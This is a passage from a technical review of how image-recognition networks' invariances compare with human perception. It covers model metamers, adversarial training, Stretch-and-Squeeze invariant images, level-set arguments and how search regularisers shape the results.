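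The search may not return typical metamers. This doesn't undermine the basic finding, because if a network shared people's invariances, people would recognise all of its metamers, including unusual ones. Feather and colleagues concede that atypical metamers could affect comparisons between networks, if the search finds unrecognisable metamers more easily in some than in others. Passing the test also proves little by itself. A program that copied its input would pass, because the only image it would treat as identical to the original is the original itself.

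Training with class labels does not explain the decline in recognition, even though a network that only has to output "goose" can discard nearly everything else about an image. Feather and colleagues found much the same decline in four self-supervised networks, which learn without labels by giving similar outputs to different views of the same photograph, such as two crops. Some of these networks had more recognisable metamers at intermediate layers, but recognition again approached chance by the end of the network. Reliance on texture does not explain the decline either. Two networks trained on stylised photographs, which keep an object's shape but take their textures from paintings, had metamers as unrecognisable as those of their standard counterparts.

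People also could not recognise metamers from the last stage of HMAX, a much shallower model that imitates cells in the visual cortex with alternating steps of filtering and pooling, so the problem is not specific to deep networks. Two speech-recognition networks showed the same pattern, and their late-layer metamers sounded like noise.

### Adversarial training helps, and smoothing helps less

Adversarial training was the most effective change to training. Feather and colleagues tested three ResNet-50s and two AlexNets trained this way, and people recognised the metamers of all five significantly more often than those of the corresponding standard networks. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not give the same benefit. However, metamers from the late layers of the adversarially trained networks were still less recognisable than natural photographs. The scores also somewhat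 overstate how recognisable these metamers are, because with only 16 options people can often choose correctly even when a picture is severely distorted.

Recognition rates for individual pictures varied widely around the average. In a follow-up with 40 participants, people largely agreed about which metamers from the final layer of a robust AlexNet were recognisable. Some were identified correctly by everyone who saw them and others by nobody, even though people easily recognised the original photographs. The network had apparently kept the information people need to recognise some photographs but not others.

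Metamers from robust networks look less noisy than those from standard ones. Perhaps, then, the standard networks' metamers contain a recognisable object under a layer of fine noise, and a smoother search would reveal it. Feather and colleagues tested this on a standard AlexNet by adding a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels,

Σ [(xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − xᵢ,ⱼ)² + (xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − xᵢ,ⱼ)²],

along with a second penalty that discouraged extreme pixel values. People recognised these smoother metamers more often, but still less often than the robust AlexNet's unsmoothed ones, and much less often than natural photographs.

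The smoothness penalty also makes it harder to match the reference activations. At the strongest setting, only 2 of 400 metamers for AlexNet's first layer passed the checks, so the researchers had to use different strengths for different layers. Even then, the smoothed metamers tended to match less well. If a clear picture had been hidden under removable noise, smoothing should have exposed it without worsening the match.

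### More robust does not mean more recognisable

A network's resistance to adversarial attacks (its robustness) is a poor guide to how recognisable its metamers are. Across 26 vision networks, the rank correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.73, but most of it came from the gap between networks with and without adversarial training. Feather and colleagues then examined 25 robust networks from a public benchmark, which varied widely in both respects. Among these, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant (p = 0.10). With so few networks, a moderate relationship could easily go undetected, so this result does not rule out a connection.

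A comparison of two modified AlexNets gives stronger evidence. At several points AlexNet keeps only every second or fourth position in its grid of activations. Unless the activations are blurred first, this makes fine patterns look like coarse ones, an effect called aliasing. LowpassAlexNet adds this blur. VOneAlexNet instead begins with fixed filters modelled on the primary visual cortex and adds noise to their output during training. The two networks resisted ordinary adversarial attacks about equally well, and much better than the standard AlexNet. But people recognised LowpassAlexNet's metamers substantially more often than VOneAlexNet's. The improvement was mainly in metamers from intermediate layers, with little in those from the final layers.

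VOneAlexNet's metamers were less recognisable than LowpassAlexNet's, but it is hard to attribute this difference to robustness because VOneAlexNet was better at resisting two further attacks. One attack turned noise into pictures that a network assigns to a chosen class, and the other produced the feature adversaries of Sabour and colleagues.

A network can have one of the two properties without the other because they concern different sets of pictures. A robust network labels as "goose" every picture that people cannot distinguish from the goose photograph. A network passes the metamer test if people recognise a goose in every picture that the network cannot distinguish from that photograph. A network that labelled every picture "goose" would be perfectly robust, since no attack could change the label, but it would fail the metamer test as badly as possible.

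Recognisability is also hard to predict from other common measures of a network's quality. Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between recognisability and accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images, such as corrupted photographs and line drawings (rank correlations of −0.16 and −0.17 on two benchmarks). Networks whose activations better predicted neural responses in monkeys did not reliably have more recognisable metamers either. The highest correlation, 0.45, was for the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage in the visual system, and was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

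### Invariances that belong to one network

Feather and colleagues gave each network's metamers to all the others to test whether networks in general respond to patterns that people cannot see. If they do, a goose metamer from one network should also be classified as a goose by the others. Other networks generally failed to recognise metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50, as people had. They did better with metamers from robust networks and with those from LowpassAlexNet's intermediate layers.

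When people recognised a layer's metamers more often, other networks tended to as well. Across the 219 layers, the rank correlation between people's recognition rate and the other networks' average rate was above 0.85. The researchers concluded that many of the network invariances that people lack are idiosyncratic, meaning that they are specific to one network. Adversarial training seems to remove some of these rather than just replace them with new ones, because other networks recognised the metamers of adversarially trained networks more easily.

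Images that reproduce the late activations of a standard ResNet-50 mostly do not reproduce those of other networks. This fits Sabour and colleagues' earlier finding that a feature adversary matches the reference image for only one network at a time. It also counts against one simple explanation of the noise-like metamers, that all networks trained on ImageNet learn the same hidden code for each class. The ResNet-50 may still respond to real regularities in photographs.

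People might have idiosyncratic invariances too. A picture that one person's visual system treats as equivalent to a goose photograph could look like noise to everyone else. Nobody can run the search on a brain, because it requires every activation and the gradients. Feather and colleagues reply that adversarial training and reduced aliasing both made networks less idiosyncratic, so a recognition system need not be as idiosyncratic as a standard network. That is a good reason to think networks can improve, but it doesn't establish that people lack idiosyncratic invariances.

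### Matching several networks at once

If much of the mismatch is specific to individual networks, a picture that matches the reference image in several networks at once should be easier to recognise. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*. Their search also starts from noise. It takes ten steps towards matching one network's activations, then ten towards matching the next network's, cycling through the networks for 40,000 steps in total. They matched activations in layers at about 20%, 50% and 80% of each network's depth.

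At the deepest of these layers, metamers from single networks were unrecognisable, as before. Metamers for a group of four standard convolutional networks (AlexNet, two ResNets and a ConvNeXt) were recognisable and looked fairly natural. Those for robust convolutional networks also did well. But metamers for a group of four standard vision transformers were neither natural-looking nor recognisable, and those for four robust transformers looked natural but were hard to recognise.

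Lukas and colleagues measured recognisability by checking whether other classifiers gave the metamer and the reference image the same class. This is a reasonable substitute for human observers, because people and networks agreed closely in the 2023 experiments. But that agreement was for metamers of single networks, and people and classifiers might disagree about the robust transformers' metamers, which look natural but are poorly classified.

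Some of the improvement for convolutional networks is also to be expected from adding constraints. A picture that matches the reference image in four networks must belong to all four sets of metamers, and their overlap can be no larger than any one set. The overlap excludes any picture that at least one of the networks could distinguish from the reference image. Recognisability could therefore improve somewhat even if the networks shared no humanlike concept of an object. The standard transformers' failure suggests that the number of constraints is not the only thing that matters. Either these networks share invariances that people lack, or the search works poorly on them. The deepest matched layer was also well short of the final layers, where recognition had been worst in the earlier experiments.

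### Searching for people's own metamers

*MAME*, published in August 2026, describes a method for finding the limits of human perception directly. The method starts from a photograph instead of noise, changes it along directions defined by a network, and uses each participant's answers to decide how large the next change should be. The researchers chose a robust ResNet-50 as the guiding network because Feather and colleagues' results suggested that its metamers were among the closest to people's.

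To define the directions, they took the activations Fᵢₖ of each filter i at each position k and computed

Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ Fᵢₖ Fⱼₖ.

This table, called a Gram matrix, records how strongly each pair of filters responds together but not where in the picture, so it captures something like texture. A statistical method called independent component analysis then extracted the main ways these tables vary across 1,000 photographs. The experiment used three of these components from each of three layers: the first, a later one, and the last before the classifier.

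Eight participants kept their eyes on a central point while three pictures appeared to one side for 200 milliseconds each. The first two were the original and the altered photograph in random order. The third repeated one of them, and participants had to say which. Two correct answers in a row made the next alteration smaller, and a mistake made it larger. The procedure therefore converged on the size of change that a participant could detect about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

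At 4 degrees from the centre of gaze, the average threshold was 50.7 for the first layer, 0.51 for the later layer and 0.17 for the last. These thresholds are in standard deviations of each component across photographs, which are not fully comparable between layers, so the researchers also compared the altered pictures with the originals directly. They used contrast differences, LPIPS and two other measures. By every measure, first-layer changes had to be larger before people noticed them. *MAME* concludes that the network's early features are less well aligned with human vision than its late ones.

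This is compatible with the earlier experiments, in which early layers produced the most recognisable metamers. Those experiments tested whether people could still name an object after changes that do not affect a network's response, whereas *MAME* tests whether people notice changes that do affect it. A first layer that preserves nearly every detail does well in the recognition experiments because its metamers closely resemble the original. It can still do badly in *MAME* if it responds to details that people miss in a brief glimpse away from the centre of gaze. *MAME* also cannot reveal excessive invariance in the guiding network, since every direction it explores changes that network's response.

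### Newer vision encoders

The large networks in Feather and colleagues' second experiment come from papers published between 2019 and 2022. In *Generating Metamers of Human Scene Understanding*, Raina, Leite and colleagues (2026) used a more recent vision transformer, DINOv2, which learns without labels. In their main experiment, 45 people looked freely at photographs of scenes until they had fixated between one and ten places. The screen then went blank for five seconds while a diffusion model generated a new version of the scene from DINOv2's detailed features of the places where the person had looked and its features of a blurred copy of the whole scene. Participants then saw either the original or the new version for 200 milliseconds and judged whether it was the same scene as before.

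People accepted many of the generated scenes as the originals. When the scenes were based on a person's own fixations, similarity in high-level, semantic features best predicted a "same" judgement, although features at every level contributed.

These scenes are metamers of human understanding and memory, and they do not show whether DINOv2 would pass the 2023 test. The diffusion model, trained on photographs, supplied much of their natural appearance, and the finished scenes did not have to reproduce DINOv2's activations to the originals. A search that started from noise and matched one of DINOv2's late layers might still produce pictures in which people recognise nothing.

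## How far can an image change before a class unit stops responding?

A search for metamers fixes all the activations in a layer and does not reward differences from the reference image. Tausani and colleagues' method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, instead tries to hold the response of only one unit, such as the logit for "cup", while making the picture as different from the reference image as possible. This estimates how much change the unit tolerates, and what kind.

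### The search

The reference image is usually the unit's most exciting image, the one that makes it respond most strongly. Nobody can test every image, so in practice it is the best one a search finds. Tausani and colleagues used 500 rounds of XDREAM, an evolutionary search that repeatedly varies a set of images and favours those that raise the response. A most exciting image is only one example of what the unit responds to. Repeating the search gives more examples, but the search doesn't favour images that differ from the first, so they may cover only a small part of the unit's range.

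Stretch-and-Squeeze adjusts a list of 4,096 numbers, called a code, rather than adjusting pixels directly. A pretrained image generator turns the code into a colour picture. The generator learned from naturalistic images, so it acts as a generative prior. The researchers chose an older generator over a modern diffusion model because they expected a diffusion model to add photorealistic details that units in early and middle layers don't encode.

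An evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) searches the codes. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw 50 codes from a bell-shaped distribution and turn each into a picture.
2. Run the pictures through the network, recording the unit's response and the activations at a chosen earlier layer.
3. Rank the pictures on two goals.
4. Move and reshape the distribution to favour codes like the best 30%.

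The two goals depend on the kind of image wanted. Let x* be the reference image, A(x) the activations at the earlier layer (or simply the pixels) and a(x) the unit's response. For an invariant image, the algorithm tries to

maximise ‖A(x) − A(x*)‖ and minimise |a(x) − a(x*)|.

For an adversarial image, it tries to

minimise ‖A(x) − A(x*)‖ and maximise |a(x) − a(x*)|.

The second pair of goals also allows the response to rise, but the response falls because a most exciting image already produces about the strongest response the search can find.

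The goals in each pair conflict. The reference image keeps the response perfectly but has not changed, while an unrelated picture may be far from the reference but fail to activate the unit. The researchers used Pareto ranking rather than a weighted sum of the two goals, whose result would depend on the weights. One picture dominates another if it is at least as good on both goals and better on one. The pictures that no other picture dominates form the first front, those dominated only by pictures in the first front form the second, and so on.

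Suppose picture A is at a distance of 250 from the reference and the unit's response has fallen by 30%, B is at 270 with a fall of 40%, and C is at 240 with a fall of 45%. A and B share the first front because B is farther from the reference but A keeps more of the response. C ranks below both because it is worse on both goals. In the search for invariant images, the algorithm ranks A above B because it orders each front by how well the response has held up. Tausani and colleagues chose this rule because keeping the response was the harder goal to reach. The ranking has no weights to tune, but it still favours keeping the response over moving farther from the reference.

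The search has to reward both the unit's response and distance from the reference image. When it rewarded only the response, it found pictures that excited the unit but were about as far from the reference as the random pictures it started with. When it rewarded only distance, the pictures moved farther from the reference, but the response stayed near its low starting level.

Unlike the search for metamers, the algorithm needs no gradients, so it could in principle work on neurons in a living brain. Researchers can record only a few neurons there at a time. To imitate this limit, Tausani and colleagues measured distance using 100 randomly chosen units of the 200,704 in a middle layer, and the search still found similar kinds of images.

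### Results for 77 class units

The main experiment used the logits of 77 classes in a robust ResNet-50, with distance measured in pixels and ten runs per class for each kind of image. On average, the invariant images were at an L2 distance of 271 from the most exciting image, and the unit's response had fallen by 34%. The adversarial images were at a distance of 72, and the response had fallen by 111%. The response can fall by more than 100% because logits can be negative.

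Each picture contains 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1, so two pictures can be at most √150,528, or about 388, apart. Two photographs from the same ImageNet class are about 143 apart on average. At a distance of 271, a typical value has changed by about 0.70. A mid-grey value can change by at most 0.5, so many dark areas must have become light and many light areas dark.

A 34% fall is too large to count as strict invariance, but the response started unusually high, so the unit was still responding very strongly by the standard of ordinary photographs. The researchers stopped a run early once at least 90% of its current pictures excited the unit as much as the most effective of about 1.2 million ImageNet training photographs. About 37% of the runs for invariant images met this standard. The others ran for the full 500 rounds, and their final response averaged 85% of the response to that photograph.

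Tausani and colleagues also rotated, shifted and rescaled the most exciting images. Even the most extreme versions stayed closer to the originals in pixel distance than the invariant images did, but they reduced the unit's response substantially more. The researchers conclude that their method finds the kinds of variation a unit has learned to tolerate, which tests with transformations chosen in advance can miss.

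The comparison favours Stretch-and-Squeeze, however, because its search maximised pixel distance and the rotations did not. Reversing light and dark changes nearly every pixel, yet a person may still see a cup. Shifting the cup slightly changes fewer pixels but may affect the network more. The result is good evidence that these units tolerate large changes in brightness, but a greater pixel distance doesn't mean that people would find those changes greater than the rotations.

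The "adversarial" images need similar caution. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports that changes with an L2 size of 30, designed with robust networks, can steer people towards seeing a chosen category. At sizes up to 30, changes designed with a standard network never passed the paper's 10% threshold for this effect. A change of 72 designed with a robust network could therefore easily alter what people see.

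Tausani and colleagues acknowledge that their changes looked meaningful rather than like noise. They attribute the large distance partly to their goal, because stopping a unit from responding is more demanding than changing the network's answer. They did not ask people to name the resulting images. If people also stop seeing the original object, then the correct label has changed along with the unit's response, and the images are not sensitivity-based adversarial examples.

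### Stretching pixels, middle layers and deep layers

Measuring distance at a different layer changes which images count as far away. The researchers compared three places to measure it in ResNet-50: the pixels, a middle layer and a deep layer shortly before the class scores.

- With distance measured in pixels, the invariant images differed from the reference mainly in luminance and contrast.
- With distance measured at the middle layer, they differed mainly in texture and colour.
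- With distance measured at the deep layer, the viewpoint or pose changed, or several copies of the object appeared.

A change to the image increases the distance measured at a layer only if it still affects that layer's activations. If the early layers largely discard overall brightness, changing it adds little distance in deep layers, so the search has to change something else.

The design of ResNet-50 probably explains some of the changes in pose and arrangement. The deep layer has 512 filters at each of 49 positions in a 7 by 7 grid. Soon after this layer, the network averages each filter's activations over a grid of the same size, and the class units receive only these averages. Moving part of an object to another position can therefore change the deep layer's activations greatly while hardly affecting the averages.

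The descriptions "texture" and "pose" come from looking at the pictures, but a simple classifier confirmed that the three groups differ. Given a few tens of numbers summarising each picture's pixels, it identified the stretched layer with almost perfect accuracy for the standard network and more than 80% accuracy for the robust one. Guessing would have been right a third of the time. This result doesn't show that the descriptions are right.

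For one unit of the robust network, which responds to chickadees (small birds), Tausani and colleagues generated 500 invariant images per layer and estimated how many independent ways the images varied. A method that allows for curved sets gave estimates of 10 to 30, while one that assumes flat sets needed 230 to 340 dimensions to cover 95% of the variation. The large gap suggests that the set of invariant images is strongly curved. Both methods gave the lowest number for pixels and the highest for the middle layer. Because the search favours images far from the reference, these estimates describe the outer parts of the set and may not hold for all of it.

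### What people and other classifiers recognised

To find out whether the object was still visible, the researchers used photographs instead of most exciting images as references. They took ten photographs from each of 12 ImageNet categories, including "goldfish", "candle", "grand piano" and "cup". For each photograph they made six invariant images, one for each of the three layers in both a standard and a robust ResNet-50. They also included the original photographs and most exciting images from both networks, for a total of 1,080 pictures.

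Twenty-five people each classified 540 of these. Each picture appeared for 50 milliseconds, followed by a 20-millisecond blank and 200 milliseconds of noise. The participant then chose one of the 12 categories. Guessing would be right 8.3% of the time. Feather and colleagues showed images for much longer in their metamer experiments (300 milliseconds), so scores from the two studies aren't directly comparable.

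People recognised the robust network's invariant images far more often than the standard network's. But the effect of depth was opposite in the two networks. For the robust network, people did best when the search had stretched the pixels, worse for the middle layer and worst for the deep layer. For the standard network, they did best with the deep layer, and the other two did not differ significantly. (The supplement prints the standard network's comparison of deep and middle layers with the opposite sign, but its other comparisons fit only the trend described here.)

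Tausani and colleagues ran the same 12-way test on six other network designs, each in a standard and a robust version. They also tested these networks on metamers of the same 120 photographs, made with Feather and colleagues' method. The table shows the average accuracy of these classifiers.

| Source network | Layer | Stretch-and-Squeeze, standard classifiers | Stretch-and-Squeeze, robust classifiers | Metamers, standard classifiers | Metamers, robust classifiers |
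|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Pixels | 39.7% | 22.4% | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| Standard | Middle | 47.6% | 25.6% | 93.9% | 88.3% |
| Standard | Deep | 77.9% | 63.6% | 31.0% | 12.1% |
| Robust | Pixels | 84.3% | 93.6% | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| Robust | Middle | 72.2% | 85.7% | 99.7% | 98.5% |
| Robust | Deep | 72.1% | 88.8% | 99.4% | 99.0% |

The classifiers show the same rise with depth for the standard network. Their decline for the robust network is less regular. It occurs between the pixels and the middle layer, then stops or partly reverses. The averages have standard errors of up to 10 percentage points, so the smaller differences between rows may not be meaningful.

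Tausani and colleagues conclude in their abstract that adversarial training with an L2 limit fails to make high-level invariances more interpretable. The table shows only that the advantage of adversarial training shrinks with depth, not that it disappears for every observer. Robust classifiers recognised 88.8% of the robust network's deep-layer images, against 63.6% of the standard network's. Only the standard classifiers did slightly better on the standard network's images (77.9% against 72.1%), and that difference is within the measurement error.

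Some of the robust network's advantage may have little to do with invariance. People also recognised its most exciting images far more often than the standard network's, and those images did not come from a search for how far an image can change while the unit still responds. A robust class unit may respond most strongly to things people can recognise, which would make almost any image that excites it easier to name.

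Another possible reason the standard network's images became more recognisable with depth is that the search preserved the unit's response better at deeper layers. In the 77-class experiment, 87% of this network's pixel-stretching runs reached the 500-round limit, compared with 33% for the middle layer and 6% for the deep layer. The pixel-stretching runs that reached the limit ended with a response averaging 77% of the best photograph's, compared with 96% at the other two layers. This can't explain the robust network's decline in recognisability, because its runs also succeeded more often with depth. The comparison is also indirect, since the recognition test used photographs as reference images and the 77-class experiment did not.

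In an earlier version of the experiment, the smaller standard classifiers (AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet18) recognised the robust network's images more often than the standard network's, as people did. The larger ones (ResNet101, ConvNeXt-Base and RegNetX-16GF) did about equally well on both. The larger classifiers evidently used something in the standard network's images that people could not use in a 50-millisecond glimpse.

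### Other robust networks and transformers

The decline with depth may be specific to networks trained with an L2 limit. Tausani and colleagues repeated the test with a ResNet-50 trained against L∞ changes of up to 4 brightness levels out of 255. Other networks trained with the same kind of limit recognised its invariant images at least as well when the search had stretched deeper layers as when it had stretched shallower ones, and sometimes almost perfectly at every depth. Standard networks recognised them less often. The researchers suggest that L∞-robust networks share many invariances, even in deep layers. They did not run this test on people, who may lack those invariances.

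They also tested two vision transformers, one trained on ImageNet and the other a CLIP image encoder with an added layer of class units. As before, stretching the pixels mainly changed luminance, and other classifiers had trouble recognising the results. Unlike in ResNet-50, stretching a middle layer or a late one produced similar-looking images that were about equally recognisable. This fits the view that transformers divide their processing into less distinct stages. Images from the CLIP encoder were slightly but consistently easier for other classifiers to recognise.

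### What the search leaves free

Stretch-and-Squeeze holds only one unit's response roughly constant, so it can reach many images that a metamer search would reject, and it searches for those farthest from the reference image. At the deep layer of the robust network, metamers were at an average distance of 8 from their reference images, compared with 239 between two photographs of the same class and 406 between Stretch-and-Squeeze images and their references. Other classifiers recognised nearly all of the robust network's metamers but fewer of its Stretch-and-Squeeze images, as one would expect if most of the deep layer's information about the object lies outside any single class score.

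The standard network's deep-layer metamers are harder to interpret. Their average distance from the reference images was 357, only slightly less than the 385 between photographs of the same class. By this measure they matched the layer poorly, so their low accuracy in the table (31.0% and 12.1%) is weak evidence about what a close match would look like.

Keeping one class unit's response steady also doesn't guarantee that the network's prediction stays the same, because the prediction depends on the other 999 logits too. Suppose a photograph of a cup has a logit of 20 for "cup" and 8 for "teapot", and an altered version has 13 for "cup" and 16 for "teapot". The "cup" unit has kept 65% of its response, but the softmax now gives "cup" a probability of less than 5%. Nothing in the objective of the search for invariant images prevents this.

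Tausani and colleagues report that, in the 77-class experiment, most of the invariant images excited the class unit as strongly as the top 0.1% of natural photographs. One class makes up about 0.1% of ImageNet's training photographs, so a response this strong would normally come from a picture of the right object, and the network would probably name it correctly. But a generated picture can excite several class units at once, which ordinary photographs rarely do, and the paper does not report which class the ResNet-50s themselves assigned to the invariant images.

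The 12-way test doesn't settle the matter either, because it used other classifiers and excluded 988 of the 1,000 possible answers. When people cannot find a cup in one of these images, we can conclude that the "cup" unit responds to something other than a recognisable cup. We would need all of the network's logits to know whether it would also classify the picture as a cup, which the image must satisfy to be an invariance-based adversarial example for that class. The definition also requires people to agree on a different class, and a wrong choice among 12 buttons may be only a guess.

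## What may be inferred from an invariant image, and what comes from the method?

An invariant image does not by itself show that a network ignores the features that changed, though this is the usual inference. If people see a terrier where there was a goose and the network's output stays the same, something else in the picture may have cancelled the effect of the visible change. The picture's appearance may also depend heavily on the search that found it, and people's answers on how researchers asked the question.

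### Every classifier has invariant images

One objection is that finding an invariant image is no discovery, because such images are bound to exist. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that the images sharing a given score form a smooth surface of d − 1 dimensions, where d is the number of values in an image, if the score varies smoothly with the pixels and its gradient is not zero at any of those images.

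The theorem makes no assumption about training or accuracy. A classifier with smooth scores that classified every picture as people do would still have level sets of 150,527 dimensions in the space of ordinary ImageNet inputs. The number of invariant images therefore does not distinguish good classifiers from bad ones. If only the chosen class has to match, any misclassified photograph counts as an invariant image, which is why Tramèr and colleagues limit the size of the change.

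Balasubramanian and colleagues concede that the existence of level sets means little, but they argue that the sets' extent matters, since Level Set Traversal gets close to almost any target photograph. They add that if the "goose" set extended towards only one other class, extra training on pairs from those two classes might shrink it. Extensions towards pictures of every other class would be much harder to remove.

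This argument is better, but reach alone adds less than it seems to. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that a change too small to notice could make a network assign any picture they tried to a wrong class of their choosing. If every terrier photograph has a nearly identical image that the network confidently labels "goose", then the set of confident "goose" images must pass close to every terrier photograph. The set's reach follows from ordinary adversarial sensitivity. The high-confidence straight lines do not, and they are the more informative finding, but they still don't show whether the network ignores the dog.

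### Ignored or outweighed

Suppose a classifier measures the shape and texture of the animal in a picture, each as 1 for a typical goose and −1 for a typical terrier. It also measures a faint pattern that people cannot see, which is 0 in ordinary photographs. It answers "goose" when the following score is positive:

score = 0 × shape + 1 × texture + 10 × faint pattern.

A goose photograph has the values (1, 1, 0) for shape, texture and the faint pattern, and a score of 1. Flipping the shape gives (−1, 1, 0), and the score is still 1. Flipping the texture as well gives (−1, −1, 0) and a score of −1, but adding 0.2 of the faint pattern returns the score to −1 + 2 = 1.

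Both (−1, 1, 0) and (−1, −1, 0.2) are invariant images, but for different reasons. The first has only its shape flipped, which has no effect because the classifier ignores shape. The second also has its texture flipped, which the classifier does use, but the faint pattern outweighs it. Removing the faint pattern distinguishes the two, because the second image's score falls to −1 while the first, which has no pattern to remove, keeps its score of 1. The fall shows that the classifier uses at least one visible feature. To find out which, shape and texture must also be flipped one at a time.

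The near-terrier that a standard ResNet-50 labels "goose" differs from the terrier photograph by about 2 brightness levels out of 255. Without that difference, the image would be the terrier photograph itself, which the network labels as a terrier if it classifies the photograph correctly. We therefore cannot conclude that the dog has no effect on the network. For the robust ResNet-50, the typical difference is about 7 levels, more than the 4 that the network was trained to withstand. This larger difference may outweigh the visible dog there too.

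However, the terrier photograph probably contains faint patterns too. A hypothetical second classifier uses only faint patterns, and its score is 10 × faint pattern. In this second example, ordinary goose photographs have a faint pattern of 0.1 and terrier photographs have one of −0.1. The table compares the two classifiers.

| Picture | Score from texture and faint pattern | Score from faint pattern only |
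|---|---|---|
| Goose photograph | 1 | 1 |
| Terrier photograph | −1 | −1 |
| Terrier photograph with 0.2 of the pattern added | 1 | 1 |
| Terrier photograph with no faint pattern at all | −1 | 0 |

The first three rows are identical, so one would have to undo the researcher's change and also remove the photograph's natural faint detail.

With real pictures this is difficult, because nobody knows exactly which pattern to set to zero. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, note that when an attack makes tiny changes across the whole picture, a small rotation or rescaling usually restores the original answer. This suggests that such attacks outweigh the features behind that answer but leave the network able to use them. Blurring removes fine detail more directly, but it also removes visible texture and produces pictures unlike the training photographs. Researchers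 would need to blur ordinary photographs by the same amount. If the network still recognises blurred terriers, whatever survives the blurring is enough for it to recognise them.

Testing one feature at a time can mislead when features are redundant. Suppose a classifier's score is the larger of two features, shape and texture, each of which is either 1 or −1. When both are 1, flipping either one leaves the score at 1, and only flipping both lowers it to −1. Each feature looks ignored when tested alone, although the classifier uses both. A claim that a network ignores a feature therefore holds only for the reference images tested and the values the other features had in those tests.

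### Too sensitive and not sensitive enough

The weights in the toy example range from 0 to 10. Balasubramanian and colleagues use a linear map to explain why such unequal sensitivity can cause both kinds of failure. Let f(x) = Ax, where A is an invertible matrix. Different inputs then always give different outputs, but some changes to the input can still affect the output far more than others.

The singular value decomposition writes A as UΣVᵀ. The matrices U and V only rotate or reflect, which preserves length, and Σ stretches each axis by a positive factor σᵢ. For any change v,

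σ_min ≤ ‖Av‖ / ‖v‖ ≤ σ_max.

The upper limit, σ_max, corresponds to the most effective adversarial change, and the lower limit, σ_min, to the change that alters the output least. Their ratio, κ = σ_max / σ_min, is the condition number.

If σ_max = 10 and σ_min = 0.1, then κ = 100. A change of length 0.2 in the most sensitive direction moves the output by 2, while a change in the least sensitive direction must have length 20 to move it as far. Multiplying the whole matrix by 0.1 reduces both effects to 0.2, so the small change does less harm, but the large change becomes harder to detect in the output. Rescaling leaves κ the same, so it can reduce one problem only by making the other worse.

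The compromise is unavoidable only when κ is large. A matrix that only rotates its input has a κ of 1 and neither problem. The argument also leaves open what changes along the insensitive direction. Low sensitivity is desirable if that is overall brightness, but a fault if it is the difference between a goose and a terrier. Real classifiers are not linear, and they have fewer outputs than inputs, so at any given picture a small change in some directions has no first-order effect. The linear case still shows that a network's resistance to small changes is no evidence that it responds properly to large ones.

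### How the search chooses the picture

A reference image usually has a vast number of matches, and a search returns only a handful of them. Some early studies found late layers badly out of line with human vision, while others found them fairly humanlike. In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) traced most of this disagreement to an extra term in the search.

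Their search starts from noise x₀ and looks for a picture x that minimises

‖g(x_ref) − g(x)‖ / ‖g(x_ref)‖ + λR(x),

where x_ref is the reference image and g gives the activations at the network's second-to-last layer. The term R, called a regulariser, expresses a preference among pictures, and λ sets its strength. Nanda and colleagues compared three versions:

- No regulariser, so R = 0.
- A "human-leaning" regulariser, which favours pictures that look meaningful. In the reported results, the match had to survive small random changes in colour, scale and rotation.
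- An "adversarial" regulariser, which rewards a large LPIPS distance from the reference image.

They then scored each network by the share of generated images that were closer to the reference image than to the starting noise, again as measured by LPIPS. The table gives some of the results.

| Network and training data | No regulariser | Human-leaning | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0% | 16% | 0% |
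| Robust ResNet-50, ImageNet | 51% | 46% | 14% |
| Standard ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 21% | 1% |
| Robust ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 63% | 79% | 0.3% |
| Robust VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.3% | 41% | 1% |

The scores are averages over four versions of LPIPS, which often gave widely different results, so the difference between 51% and 46% means nothing. But the larger shifts are hard to dismiss, such as the robust VGG16 looking completely unlike human vision in one column and moderately like it in the next, with the same weights and reference images.

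The searches support different inferences. The reference image always matches itself perfectly, so a search that favours natural pictures strongly enough could in principle find a good-looking match for any network. Finding one therefore tells us little about the network. The adversarial search looks for a match that people would reject, and a single one refutes the claim that people share all of the network's invariances. A search with no regulariser shows where gradient descent from noise happens to end up.

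Nanda and colleagues recommend comparing networks without a regulariser, because the adversarial one pushes nearly all of their scores close to zero. That is sensible for ranking, though the ranking then reflects the search as well as the network. Feather and colleagues also avoid regularisers, except in a side test of a smoothness penalty, arguing that they can hide how far a network's preferred patterns are from anything meaningful.

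The adversarial scores warrant some caution because LPIPS was used both to guide the search and to score the results, and a search can exploit weaknesses in the measure that guides it. The printed examples look nothing like their reference images, but Nanda and colleagues' human surveys covered only pictures made without a regulariser.

Those surveys also show that the result depends heavily on whether people or the LPIPS metric judge the pictures. When people had to say whether a picture from the robust ImageNet ResNet-50 looked more like the reference image or the starting noise, they chose the reference 99.5% of the time, against 54% for LPIPS. For the standard ResNet-50, people chose the reference only 5% of the time. LPIPS separated the standard networks from the robust ones, but it greatly understated how much the robust networks' pictures looked like the reference to people. The test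 was also easy, since a few patches of the right colour may be enough to make a picture look more like a photograph than like noise. In a harder test, people matched 97% of the robust network's pictures to the correct one of three similar photographs. This is consistent with Feather and colleagues' finding that late metamers from robust networks are harder to recognise than photographs, because people can match two pictures without being able to name what either shows.

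Changing the task can even reverse a comparison between early and late layers, as the contrast between *MAME* and the naming experiments shows.

A generative prior restricts the search further, because the search can return only images that the generator can produce. If it finds a natural-looking image that people assign to a different class, the prior makes the result more convincing, because nobody can dismiss the image as noise. But if every image it returns looks sensible, the generator may be the reason. Stretch-and-Squeeze, for example, cannot find a noise-like match outside its generator's range, however strongly the unit would respond to it.

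### Optimised pictures may take a different route

Even if the match is perfect, the network may process the generated picture differently from photographs. Researchers have examined this most closely for feature visualisations, which are pictures optimised to activate a chosen unit as strongly as possible. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks in which these pictures are unrelated to how the unit responds to photographs.

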